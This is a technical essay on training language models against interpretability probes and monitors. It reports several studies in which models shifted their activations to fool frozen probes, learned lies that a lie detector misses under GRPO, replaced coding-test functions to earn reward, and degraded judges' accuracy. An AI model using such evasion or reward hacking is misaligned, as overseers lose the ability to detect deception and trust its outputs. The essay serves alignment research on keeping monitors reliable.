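The most direct way to train a language model against a probe is to use gradient descent on the probe's score. The model writes an answer, and the probe scores the activations at each token. The training algorithm calculates how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect the score, then adjusts those weights to lower it. The probe's own weights stay fixed during this step.

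The gradient can't pass through the choice of words, because the model samples each token at random. Once an answer has been written, training can lower the probe's score only by changing the activations that accompany the same words. Training therefore first pushes the model to represent a harmful answer as less harmful, rather than to write a better one. The model's answers change only later, if the altered activations lead it to choose different tokens.

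### A shift that satisfies the probe

Suppose training adds the same vector δ to the activations of every token. A linear probe's score becomes

w·(h + δ) + b = (w·h + b) + w·δ

Adding the same shift δ to every activation h changes every score by w·δ but leaves the difference between any two scores, w·(h₁ − h₂), unchanged. The toy probe from earlier has w = (1.5, 1, −2) and b = −0.5, and the penalty is max(0, 1 + score). The shift δ = (−1, 0, 1) lowers every score by 3.5.

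| Answer | Activations | Score | Penalty | Activations after shift | Score | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (2, −1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | (1, −1, 1.5) | −3 | 0 |
| Harmful B | (2, 1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 | (1, 1, 1.5) | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless C | (1, −0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0.5 | (0, −0.5, 1.5) | −4 | 0 |
| Harmless D | (0, 0, 0.5) | −1.5 | 0 | (−1, 0, 1.5) | −5 | 0 |

The average penalty falls from 1.375 to zero, and the probe no longer flags any answer. But A still differs from C by (1, −0.5, 0), and both harmful answers still score higher than both harmless ones, so the AUROC remains 1.0. A probe with b = 3 instead of −0.5 would return all the original scores. The average activations of the harmful and harmless answers are also as far apart as before, so by the linear erasure theorem some linear probe must still do better than guessing.

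Gradient descent finds this shift easily. The penalty ignores the labels, so even harmless answer C incurs it. For every answer that scores above −1, the penalty pushes the activations in the same direction, −w, and these pushes add up in a weight change that affects all tokens alike.

If the experimenters refit the probe after the shift and b rises to 3, the average penalty returns to 1.375. To lower the penalty for longer, the model has to bring its harmful answers closer to the harmless ones along whatever direction the refitted probe uses, or write different answers.

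### Probes that stay fixed and probes that keep up

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares frozen and refitted probes on two models that readily help with harmful requests. One was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in tendency to refuse. The other was Llama 3 8B Instruct after the researchers had removed the direction responsible for its refusals. They also trained Qwen3-14B in a separate experiment on dishonesty.

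The researchers fitted the harmfulness probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails, a public collection with safety labels. For dishonesty, they used examples from Liars' Bench in which models had been told to deceive. At each training step, the model answered eight prompts of each kind, and the loss was

loss = average over tokens of Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ) + β × KL anchor

where zₖ is the score from probe k and β is 4 for Llama and 16 for the other two models. The probes read layer 19 for harmfulness and layers 20 to 35 for dishonesty. Training lasted 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for dishonesty, and changed only small add-on matrices, called LoRA adapters.

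The detector was a single probe or a bank of probes, linear or non-linear. With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero, but the average harmfulness of the models' answers, which another language model rated from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40. These real models showed the uniform shift, in which the scores of harmful and harmless answers fall together until the harmful ones are on the harmless side of the boundary.

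In the main alternative, the researchers updated the probes on the labelled answers after every training step. The table shows how harmful the model's answers to 40 held-out requests were, and how well a fresh linear probe could tell harmful from harmless text after training. From each run, the researchers chose the least harmful version of the model that kept at least 95% of the original's performance on tests of knowledge, maths and following instructions.

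| Model and detector | Harmfulness, frozen | Harmfulness, updated | Fresh probe AUROC, frozen | Fresh probe AUROC, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, one linear probe | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Mistral, 16 non-linear probes | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Llama, one linear probe | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Llama, 16 non-linear probes | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Before training, the harmfulness scores were 0.73 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama. Retraining the probes from scratch at every step also worked, with scores between 0.05 and 0.22, so updating the probe as the model changes probably matters most. A more elaborate detector did not help if it was frozen. In both models, training against 16 non-linear probes left more harmful behaviour than training against one linear probe.

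The frozen probes failed even though nothing in the loss rewarded harmful answers. The usual argument that a penalty favours hiding a trait depends on the trait helping the network with its task. These models could have dropped the trait without doing worse on the task, but they still shifted their activations first, presumably because that was the quickest way to lower the penalty.

The fresh probes' AUROC is a poor guide to which models had changed their behaviour. With 16 probes on Mistral, it was 0.85 whether harmfulness ended at 0.67 or 0.01. A model can recognise harmful text without that recognition controlling what it writes.

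Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, found the same separation on a larger scale. They fine-tuned eight chat models on ordinary data, with no penalty, to produce 138 new versions, many of which refused fewer harmful requests. Probes fitted to the original models and applied at the end of each request still separated harmful from harmless requests in every version, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987. That includes a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

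The difference appeared at the last token before the answer, where harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side. The gap was smaller in models whose compliance had risen more. In versions whose refusals had weakened, the median separation was 38% of the original, yet the AUROC never fell below 0.981. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it barely changes when the two groups move closer together. For a model trained against probes, Cao and colleagues' results suggest also measuring the distance between the groups just before the model answers.

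### Honesty

Qwen3-14B became more honest when trained against updated probes. On 100 prompts from MASK, the share of answers that did not contradict the model's stated beliefs rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with a bank of non-linear probes and 0.75 with a bank of linear ones. General performance stayed close to the original model's. When asked for a forceful article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers and suppressed records, whereas the trained model objected that the animal was real.

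These figures probably overstate the gains somewhat. The researchers kept the version of each model that scored highest on MASK and reported its score on the same 100 prompts, so chance could have influenced which version they kept. The gains also varied by type of prompt. With the linear probe, honesty rose from 0.17 to 0.50 on prompts asking for disinformation but stayed at 0.60 on prompts about statistics.

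This case favoured removal because the model needed little change to lose the trait. The original model already answered yes when asked plainly whether *T. rex* had existed. Training only had to make it give the same answer under pressure, and nothing in the loss rewarded lying.

Fresh probes still separated honest from dishonest answers in Liars' Bench, with AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. On MASK, probes fitted to Liars' Bench reached only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards. Probes therefore detected instructed lies about as well after training as before, but they were much worse at detecting lies told under pressure even before training. Penalising one kind of lie reduced the other, which is encouraging, but it also means that the near-perfect AUROC on Liars' Bench does not indicate how well a probe would catch the lies that remained.

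### What the models wrote instead

The loss penalizes certain activations but doesn't specify what a good answer looks like. Models trained against harmfulness probes seldom refused explicitly. In the checkpoints selected from the runs with updated probes, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful prompts. When asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model explained that a "bomb" in cooking is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

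Other answers looked like compliance but contained nothing usable, such as programs with a placeholder where the harmful part should be. Some broke down altogether, including one that promised a strategy for faking customer reviews and then counted upwards from 1. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, an earlier version of the study for a 2026 workshop, emphasises the reinterpretations and the cheerful changes of subject. The later version reports that disrupted text accounts for a large share of the responses, particularly from Mistral, so "natural" describes only some of them. In the honesty experiment, the answers stayed coherent and relevant.

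Whether this counts as removal depends on how the trait is defined. If the trait is giving usable help with harmful requests, training removed most of it on the prompts tested, and even a response that is just a list of numbers counts as a success. If the trait is willingness to go along with such requests, a model that says it will write a harmful program and then writes a fake one may still be willing but no longer able to help.

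The recipe is just as ambiguous. The model might interpret the request as being about food, or it might represent the request as dangerous and avoid it. When the researchers used a newly trained probe to score a similar answer, a dessert recipe, the word "bomb" got the highest scores, which is consistent with either explanation.

Further training gives a stronger reason to doubt that the change was deep. Four of the Llama models lost their safety after fine-tuning on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations. The harmfulness score rose from 0.09 to 0.83 in one and from 0.08 to 0.91 in another. The score of the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, which has conventional safety training, rose only from 0.11 to 0.12.

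Ordinary conversations could not have taught the models how to carry out the harmful requests, so the models must have kept that knowledge. But the conversations may have restored the habit of answering whatever a user asks, so the rapid return of compliance doesn't prove that a hidden tendency to comply was active all along. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that further training overrides the small adapter that carried the change. If so, the penalty suppressed the behaviour but left the computation behind it largely intact.

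The models were more robust when the researchers tried a different intervention, removing the direction responsible for refusals. The scores of the models trained with updated probes changed by between −0.03 and 0.07, while the original Llama's rose from 0.09 to 0.76. The trained models seldom refused explicitly, so making refusals harder had little effect on them.

### A penalty that competes with the task

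Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested a probe-based penalty on toxicity in a task that rewards it. They trained Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, to predict the text of 10,000 toxic online comments. Developers could face the same conflict if they wanted a model to learn from unfiltered web pages without picking up the pages' tone.

Each probe was a logistic classifier at layer 20, fitted to 500 of the model's own responses, which a separate text classifier had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. Wehner and Fritz added the probe's estimated probability of toxicity to the loss and kept the probe frozen. In another arm, they used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model to make one of two responses more likely relative to the other. The model wrote five responses to each comment, and either the text classifier or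 the probes picked the least and most toxic to form the pair.

| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC, probes used in training | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic text, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic text, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
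| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The original model gave toxic responses to 22% or 23% of the test comments. Training on toxic text raised this to 38%, and adding a probe penalty brought it down to 35%. This difference of three responses in 100 came from a single random seed, so it could easily be chance. A much heavier penalty hardly helped. In trial runs with ten probes, toxicity was between 32% and 42% for penalty weights (λ) from 1 to 1,000, compared with 40% without a penalty.

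The form of the penalty may explain why. Wehner and Fritz averaged the activations over all tokens in a batch before giving them to the probe. If there are n tokens and the probe's probability is p, the gradient of the penalty for each token's activations is

λ × p(1 − p) × w / n

The penalty pushes scores down in the same way for every token, toxic or not, so it directly encourages a uniform shift. This push weakens as p approaches zero. Wehner and Fritz interpret their results similarly, saying that the scores fall but mostly stay in the same order, so lowering the threshold would recover much of the probe's accuracy. The training probe's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.974 to 0.942, which is consistent with this interpretation.

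In the DPO arm, the probe only chose between finished texts, and no gradient passed through it. Training therefore rewarded changes in what the model wrote, not shifts in its activations alone. Toxicity fell to 14% or 15%. It fell slightly further, to 11%, when the text classifier chose between the texts, but that classifier had an advantage because it also measured the final toxicity.

Unexpectedly, probes worked less well after the model was trained on the text classifier's choices than after it was trained on a probe's choices. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO with a probe encourages the model to keep the features that the probe uses to tell good responses from bad ones. That is possible, but DPO changes the probabilities of texts and doesn't directly reward keeping layer 20 readable by a probe. Another possible explanation is that a model with only 11% toxic responses provides few positive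 examples for fitting and testing a probe, and those examples may be borderline. With one seed, the gap could also be noise.

Wehner and Fritz acknowledge that they can't tell whether DPO eliminated toxic thinking or left it in place behind polite responses. In both arms, a newly fitted probe usually worked about as well as a held-out one, so keeping many spare probes gained them little when they could fit new ones.

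In an early success with probes, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) fitted a sycophancy probe inside a reward model, a separate network that rates answers. The researchers subtracted the probe's score from the rating, had a language model write up to 32 comments on a poem, and kept the comment with the highest result. Choosing from more comments made the feedback depend more on whether the user liked the poem under the original ratings, but less when the probe's score was subtracted. The experiment shows that the probe contained a useful signal, but neither network's weights changed, so the language model had no opportunity to learn a different encoding.

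### Does refitting destroy readability?

Refitting the probes made training against harmfulness probes work. Neel Nanda thinks refitting would probably make such training more effective, but he fears it could also teach a model not to represent a trait in any readable form.

The harmfulness results support that concession, but probes could still detect harmfulness after training. Fresh probes reached about the same AUROC whether the model had been trained against frozen, updated or fully retrained probes. The one small sign of the effect Nanda expects was that harmfulness became harder to detect in some later layers when the researchers retrained the probes from scratch at every step.

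However, the experiment put only limited pressure on the model to become harder for probes to read. The probes learned from a fixed set of 1,500 labelled answers, while the penalty applied to answers the model had just written. Once the model started writing recipes, the penalty could fall without changing how the model represented the harmful text in the labelled set. The fresh probes used labelled text of the same kind, so they show that the model still recognised harmful answers written by others, but not how it would represent harmful intentions of its own.

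The training was also short, at 50 steps of 16 answers each, or 800 answers. Elazar and Goldberg trained their network against an adversary for 50 passes through 166,000 tweets, and they penalised the network on the same tweets they used to train the adversary. Readability did decline in their experiment, but it did not disappear. They also tried restarting the adversary from scratch at regular intervals and found no improvement.

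How much the model needs the trait may matter more than either difference. The toy residual network described earlier needed the number t to do its task, and it learned to hide t from linear probes even though they were constantly refitted. The language models could satisfy the penalty by writing something else. Refitting the probes may therefore remove a trait if the model can do without it, and otherwise lead the model to hide it, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

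During harmfulness training, the direction of the refitted probes also turned by up to about 90 degrees, so the original probe might have become useless even with a new threshold. But a probe's direction is an unreliable guide to how the model encodes a trait. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes to different samples from one unchanged model and found an average cosine similarity of 0.25, or an angle of about 75 degrees. The harmfulness probes always learned from the same labelled answers, so more of their rotation probably came from changes in the model, but we can't tell how much from the angle alone.

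Nanda presents the worry about prolonged refitting as an intuition to be tested. The harmfulness and honesty experiments show that a model can improve through dozens of refits and stay readable to the probe when better answers are easy to reach. They do not show what would happen over thousands of refits, or if lying earned the model a reward.

### Blocking a concept instead of penalising it

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Nanda and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids giving the model an incentive to lower a probe's score. Developers find the directions that represent an unwanted concept and remove them from the activations while the model trains on new data. For a single direction w, they subtract the part of the activations that lies along w, as in amnesic probing, which turns the toy activations (2, −1, 0.5) into about (1.79, −1.14, 0.78). Moving the activations along w is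 the easiest way to lower a frozen probe's score, but under CAFT it doesn't change the result of the subtraction. The later layers never receive the part along w, so training can't reward them for using it.

Blocking directions in the model helps when the training data could teach either a narrow lesson or a broad one. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may also start giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects, which is called *emergent misalignment*. If developers block the directions for malice in general, the model can still fit the data by learning only to write insecure code. Nanda thinks this seems to work to some extent, and attributes that to gradient descent having an acceptable alternative.

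Blocking a concept fails in a different way from penalizing it. If the broad concept is the best way to fit the data, training can still reward the model for representing it along another direction or in a layer the developers did not edit, as in Goodfire's example of pirate talk. CAFT also doesn't train away a trait the model already has, because it only withholds the reward for using the concept during training. Once the developers stop removing the directions, the model can use them again as it did before. A penalty could have worked on the harmful habits Mistral had from the start, whereas CAFT is better suited to habits that new training would otherwise add.

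## Detectors used as rewards or to choose training data

A detector can influence training without any gradient passing through it. Developers can subtract its score from the reward in reinforcement learning, discard the answers it flags, or use it to help choose which of two answers the model should prefer. When Wehner and Fritz used toxicity probes to help choose between answers, toxicity fell much further than when they passed gradients through the probes.

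### What the policy gradient leaves out

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model writes answer y, R(y) the task reward, and h(y) the activations that accompany the answer. If developers subtract λ times the detector's score D, the expected reward is

J = Σ π(y) × [R(y) − λD(h(y))]

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The model's weights affect both the probabilities and the activations, so the gradient of J has two parts:

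∇J = Σ ∇π(y) × [R(y) − λD(h(y))] − λ Σ π(y) × ∇D(h(y))

The first part changes how often the model writes each answer, and the second changes the activations behind an answer without changing its words.

Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates only the first part. Since ∇π(y) equals π(y) × ∇log π(y), the first part is the average of [R(y) − λD(h(y))] × ∇log π(y) over the answers that the model writes. Training can therefore sample answers, score them, and make each one more or less likely according to its reward. This method, called the policy gradient, treats the detector's score as a plain number and never calculates ∇D. By contrast, the experiments in the previous section that put a probe's score in the loss calculated ∇D for answers already written and left out the first part.

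Suppose a model lies half the time, and earns 1.0 for a lie and 0.6 for an honest answer. The detector scores lies at s = 0.9 and honest answers at 0, and λ is 1. If p is the probability of lying, then

J = p(1 − s) + 0.6(1 − p)

Raising p changes J at the rate 0.4 − s, or −0.5, so the policy gradient makes lies rarer. Lowering s would also raise J, at the rate p = 0.5, but the policy gradient leaves out this effect, so the reward does not directly lower s. It does favour any lie whose score is already low. If the lies scored 0.1, 0.4 − s would be +0.3 and training would make them more common.

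With fixed weights, the same prompt and answer produce the same activations, apart from dropout and rounding errors. Identical answers to a prompt therefore get the same detector score, so the reward can select only between different texts, not between versions of the same text that hide the trait more or less well.

The activations can still change indirectly, because the model's output depends on them. Let g be the direction in activation space that makes a lie more likely, and w the weights of a linear probe. Discouraging the lie moves the activations roughly along −g, whereas a gradient through the probe would move them along −w. For the toy probe, w = (1.5, 1, −2). If g is (1, 0, 0), each unit of movement along −g lowers the probe's score by 1.5. If g is (2, 1, 2), the score doesn't change, because g and w are at right angles. The policy gradient therefore changes the probe's score on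 a given text when the probe reads something that the model's output depends on, and otherwise only by accident.

### A lie detector that helps to label the data

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a detector that influences only the choice of training labels. In their setup, a developer has cheap labellers, who prefer a lie if they don't recognise it, and expensive labellers, who recognise lies and prefer the truth. The developer trains a lie detector on a few expensive labels, then sends an answer to an expensive labeller only if the detector flags it.

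For this they built DolusChat, a collection of 65,000 conversations written by language models. Each conversation contains several facts given to an assistant, a user's question, and two possible answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer admits the incident and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the facts given, which makes deception unusually easy to check.

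The detector was a logistic probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fitted to 5% of the data. It had an AUROC of 0.993. By moving its threshold, Cundy and Gleave could vary the share of lies it caught, known as the true positive rate. They then simulated the labellers with three rewards: 2 for a lie that the detector missed, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie that it caught. The probability of preferring the lie to the truth was

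P(lie) = e^(lie's reward) / (e^(lie's reward) + e^(truth's reward))

This gives 73% for a missed lie and 12% for a caught one, although the paper reports 5% for a caught lie. A false alarm did no harm, because the expensive labeller would find that the answer was true.

Cundy and Gleave trained models on these labels using either DPO, which learns directly from the fixed pairs, or *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a policy-gradient method. For GRPO, they first trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the labellers' preferences. The language model then wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training reinforced those that the reward model scored above the group's average.

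| Training | Lies caught during labelling | Deceptive answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The figures for the trained models come from 100 prompts each. GPT-4o judged which answers were deceptive, and it agreed with human judges 91% of the time. In the wider set of runs, GRPO models gave deceptive answers to more than 85% of prompts when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. DPO models gave deceptive answers to less than 25% of prompts at realistic detection rates, and that share rose gradually as the detector got worse.

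A simple calculation suggests that the GRPO models learned which lies the detector misses. If a model lied without regard to the detector, and the detector caught a share t of its lies, the average reward for a lie would be 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t. This exceeds the reward of 1 for telling the truth only if t is below one third. At t = 0.57 the average would be 0.29, yet the model lied 93% of the time, and nearly all its lies scored below the detector's alarm threshold.

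Many of these lies still scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave describe the answers that got past the detector as evasive or partly true, though some were plain falsehoods.

Throughout the experiment, the detector used the activations of the original model, not the model being trained, so a shift in the trained model's activations can't explain the result. The deception persisted through training only because the model worded it differently.

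### Why exploration matters

DPO and GRPO started from the same prompts, answers and labels. But DPO trains on only one pair of answers for each prompt, both written in advance. The model can learn that labellers prefer lies more often when the detector is weak, but it has little chance to learn which kinds of lie escape detection. In GRPO, the model generates eight answers of its own to each prompt, and training reinforces the ones with higher ratings. If a new kind of lie gets a high rating, the model produces it more often and then produces variations on it.

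Cundy and Gleave attribute the gap between the methods mainly to this exploration. But the comparison doesn't fully isolate exploration, because GRPO, unlike DPO, also uses a reward model. Running DPO repeatedly on answers the model has just written, with the reward model choosing between them, would help separate the two effects.

The reward model matters because the GRPO model learns about the detector's mistakes only through it. The training set held 58,500 deceptive answers. A detector that caught 95% of lies would leave about 2,900 rewarded examples of what it misses, while one that caught 57% would leave about 25,000. In one variation, Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model the exact reward for each answer instead of the labellers' noisy choices. Models trained with this reward model became deceptive at higher detection rates than models trained with the original one.

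Small improvements in the reward model's ability to recognise lies that the detector misses seem to make the trained model much more deceptive. In that variation, when the detector caught 88% of lies, the reward model recognised about 35% of the rest, and the trained model's deception rate was about 25%. When the detector caught 70%, those figures rose to about 55% and 90%. Exploration probably amplifies the difference, since each round of training starts from the answers that the last round favoured.

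False alarms can also reveal what triggers the detector. To reduce the need for expensive labels, Cundy and Gleave tried giving every flagged answer a reward of −1 without review. This worked about as well as before when the detector caught between 80% and 90% of lies. In their preliminary runs, however, deception began to rise again above 90%, where false alarms became frequent. Truthful answers that receive a low reward train the reward model to recognize features that trigger the detector whether or not an answer is true.

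The KL anchor limits how far exploration can take the model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak anchor (β below 0.05) gave about 90% undetected lies, while strengthening it brought deception down towards zero. The anchor's strength mattered much less with a detector that caught about 90% of lies. The anchor's strength hardly affected DPO.

The mathematics of the anchor explains why it can matter so much. If training maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model π₀, the best possible model writes each answer with a probability proportional to

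π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β)

If the reference model writes an undetected lie once in 10,000 answers, and that lie is rewarded 1 more than the truth, then at β = 0.1 the best model multiplies the odds of the lie by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and lies in 69% of its answers. At β = 0.2 the factor is only 148, and the model lies in 1.5% of its answers. Whether training reaches these rates depends on how often the model samples the lie. Cundy and Gleave's runs sampled 150,000 answers, so a lie that rare would appear about 15 times even if training never made it more common.

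The anchor preserves honesty here only because the reference model was mostly honest, and it would preserve deception just as well if the reference model were deceptive. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that developers of frontier models could use such a strong anchor, because developers now tend to train reasoning models with weaker ones. They found no clear trend with size across models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models may make better lie detectors, but a larger reward model may also need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses.

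### Rewards from a frozen copy

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire used probes to reward good behaviour instead of penalising bad behaviour. They wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model, to correct claims it had made up. Checking each claim with a web search during training would have been too expensive, so they trained probes to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model that had done the searches in advance.

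One probe found factual claims in the model's long answers, and a second estimated whether each claim was invented. When the second probe flagged a claim, the model had to decide, in a separate context, whether to keep, withdraw or correct it. Two further probes scored the withdrawals and corrections. The reward multiplied the relevant probe's score by ratings of whether the response was readable and on topic, so that an unreadable or off-topic response would get a low reward even if the probe scored it highly. Training ran for 360 steps.

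The two reward probes were applied to a *frozen copy* of the model, which is the original model with its weights fixed. The model in training wrote a correction, the copy processed it, and the probes scored the copy's activations. The score in the equation for ∇J therefore depends on the words of the answer but not on the weights being trained. This makes the second part of the gradient zero, so the policy gradient is the full gradient.

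With the full system, which picked the best of 32 attempts at each correction, the rate of invented facts fell by 58%. Prasad and colleagues attribute only 10 of those 58 points to the trained model inventing fewer facts to begin with. They attribute 35 to placing corrections in the answer as the model wrote it, which made later claims more careful, and 13 to the corrections themselves. The trained model's answers averaged 63.4 checkable claims, compared with 63.6 before, so it did not invent fewer facts by saying less.

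The probes also still worked after training. In a test with one random seed, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations instead of the copy's, and the share of successful corrections and withdrawals was essentially the same. The probe for invented claims, whose score was never used as a reward, flagged 61% of the invented claims when run on the trained model, and 88% of the claims it flagged were invented.

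Because the probes read the frozen copy, the model could not have raised its reward by changing its own representations, however easy that might have been. The result therefore can't support the conclusion Goodfire draws from it in its summary of *Features as Rewards*, that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". It does show that 360 steps of training caused little drift in what these probes read, which matters because drift alone could have made them inaccurate.

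The frozen copy completely removes the incentive to shift the model's activations. If they shift for any reason, the shift earns no reward, so training can't reinforce it. Three problems remain.

- The model can still find words that the copy misjudges. Cundy and Gleave's detector also read an unchanging model, and GRPO got past it.
- Nothing keeps the trained model's own activations readable. A probe fitted to the copy may gradually stop working on the trained model, although this did not happen here.
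- The copy does not have the trained model's thoughts. It reads the words and forms its own view of them. If the trained model has since learned a fact that the copy lacks, and then contradicts it, the copy may not represent the statement as false.

Because of the last point, probes on a frozen copy work more like a very good text classifier than like a detector inside the trained model. They can penalise a cognitive trait, such as a hidden intention, only if it shows in the text.

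Prasad and colleagues' task also gave the model little reason to fool the copy. The reward did not favour invented facts, and the model could usually make a good correction or an honest withdrawal. Gemini judged that successful corrections became more common during training, so the higher scores reflected real improvement. But Gemini had supplied the labels for the probes, so this check would miss any mistakes that Gemini and the probes shared, except those the researchers found by auditing examples by hand. The researchers accept that the model might learn to get past the probes with more training.

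### Penalising reward hacking

A harder test is a task where the trait earns reward. In *Steering RL Training* (December 2025), the forerunner of Wong and colleagues' study, Qwen3-4B could pass coding problems by replacing the function that tested its code. Without countermeasures, the model learned to do this within about 100 steps in every run, and the trained models did it on 79% of test problems.

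The researchers fitted a logistic probe to examples of such cheating. Whenever the probe fired, they subtracted 3 from the reward, which equals the full reward for a correct solution. They passed no gradient through the probe. None of the three runs learned to cheat, and none produced more than three successful cheats in all of training. This was better than expected, because the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. With a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate and made random errors, one run in three learned to cheat. The researchers suggest the probe may detect some precursor of cheating, but they did not test this.

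Signs of evasion appeared in a minority of the other runs. *Screening* discards flagged answers instead of penalising them. One of three runs screened by the probe learned to cheat, as did two of three screened by a language-model judge. Across the runs that cheated, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points between the first and last ten steps. In one run, the answers grew unusually long, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. In another, code comments became more frequent and less truthful. With so few runs, the researchers could not tell whether the models had adapted to the monitors or changed for other reasons.

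If a monitor used for screening discards more than half of the answers, the few cheats it misses make up a larger share of what remains, as happened in the probe-screened run that learned to cheat. Even a perfect monitor did not fully stop the cheating, which rose to 0.9% of test answers. The model often replaced the test function while also solving the problem correctly. Screening let those answers through, so the model replaced the function increasingly often.

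Wong and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten runs for each method and twice as many training steps. This time the model learned to cheat in most of the runs with a simple probe penalty. The main reason is probably that they trained their probe on other datasets, whereas the earlier researchers had trained theirs on cheating in the same kind of task. When they instead trained a probe on cheats from three of their own unmonitored runs, it suppressed cheating both in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones. Developers rarely have such examples, because they would have to let the model learn the bad behaviour first.

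Unlike Prasad and colleagues, Wong and colleagues ran their probes on the model being trained, so they could check whether its activations changed. They compared the probe's scores on the trained and original models' activations for the same text. Training with a simple penalty lowered the score by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Models can therefore learn to score lower on the same text even when no gradient passes through the probe.

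The indirect route described above may explain this. Penalising flagged answers moves the activations along directions that make those answers less likely, and the probe may measure some of these directions. If so, a lower score on the same text can mean either that the model is becoming less inclined to cheat or that it is cheating in a way that looks more innocent. The first explanation is implausible for the runs that ended in widespread cheating.

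Runs with the specially fitted probe are harder to interpret. In the seven new runs, the score on identical text fell by 0.32, more than with the simple penalty, although cheating stayed suppressed. In the three repeated runs, the score did not fall. Wong and colleagues count the drop as learned evasion. It could also reflect a weaker tendency to cheat, but then one would expect the score to fall somewhat in the repeated runs too.

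Screening caused no such drop. This fits the derivation, because discarding an answer doesn't train the model to avoid it because of its score. In some of these runs, the model still learned to cheat by using answers that the probe had misclassified from the start. When the researchers instead doubled the weight of the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, the model ended up giving almost only wrong answers in 40% of runs. The researchers regard this as another way of gaming the monitor.

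Wong and colleagues also tried probes on two other traits, and combined a lower threshold, easier problems and screening.

| Trait and what the reward favoured | Simple probe penalty | Improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in medical advice: partial reward for agreeing with a mistaken patient | No reduction | Down 22 points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole |
| Invented facts in biographies: reward for including more facts | No reduction | Down 9 points |

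The biography probe caught 68% of invented facts in the data used to fit it, but only about 30% of those that emerged in training. Prasad and colleagues succeeded on a similar trait, but they fitted their probes to the model's own answers and used a reward that did not favor invention. In the biography experiment, a model could increase its reward by adding facts, whether or not they were true.

### Does the missing gradient make a detector safer?

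People disagree about whether rewards are safer than gradients. Neel Nanda, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, finds it less worrying to use a probe's score as a reward than to train on its gradient, but doesn't know how much harder this makes the probe to break. A commenter argues the opposite, because a gradient through one probe may defeat only that probe, while reinforcement learning might teach the model a way of thinking that triggers no probe of that kind. Nanda replies that a reward model is basically a probe on a network's final layer, and that nothing really bad happened to interpretability when developers used reward models. Nanda thinks only experiments can settle how easily a probe breaks.

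Wong and colleagues found some evidence for the commenter's worry, though it concerns judges that read text. After a model was trained against one language-model judge, that judge's accuracy on the model's answers fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. All four judges read the same words, so words that mislead one may well mislead the others. Training pressure on outputs can therefore weaken held-out detectors that read those outputs, including probes on a frozen copy, even if the model's own activations don't change.

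*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* proposes a more thorough separation. Byrnes agrees that training a language model directly against interpretability tools is almost certainly a bad idea, but he thinks the human brain does something similar with less risk. People can feel distress just because they believe a distant friend is suffering. Byrnes's explanation is that some innate circuit reads the person's beliefs, much as a probe would, and turns what it finds into reward.

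According to Byrnes, the arrangement works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, updating beliefs when predictions fail and desires in response to reward. Byrnes models desires as a score computed from beliefs. The detector takes beliefs as input, but its output changes only the desires. So a person doesn't come to believe that the friend is well just because believing it would feel better.

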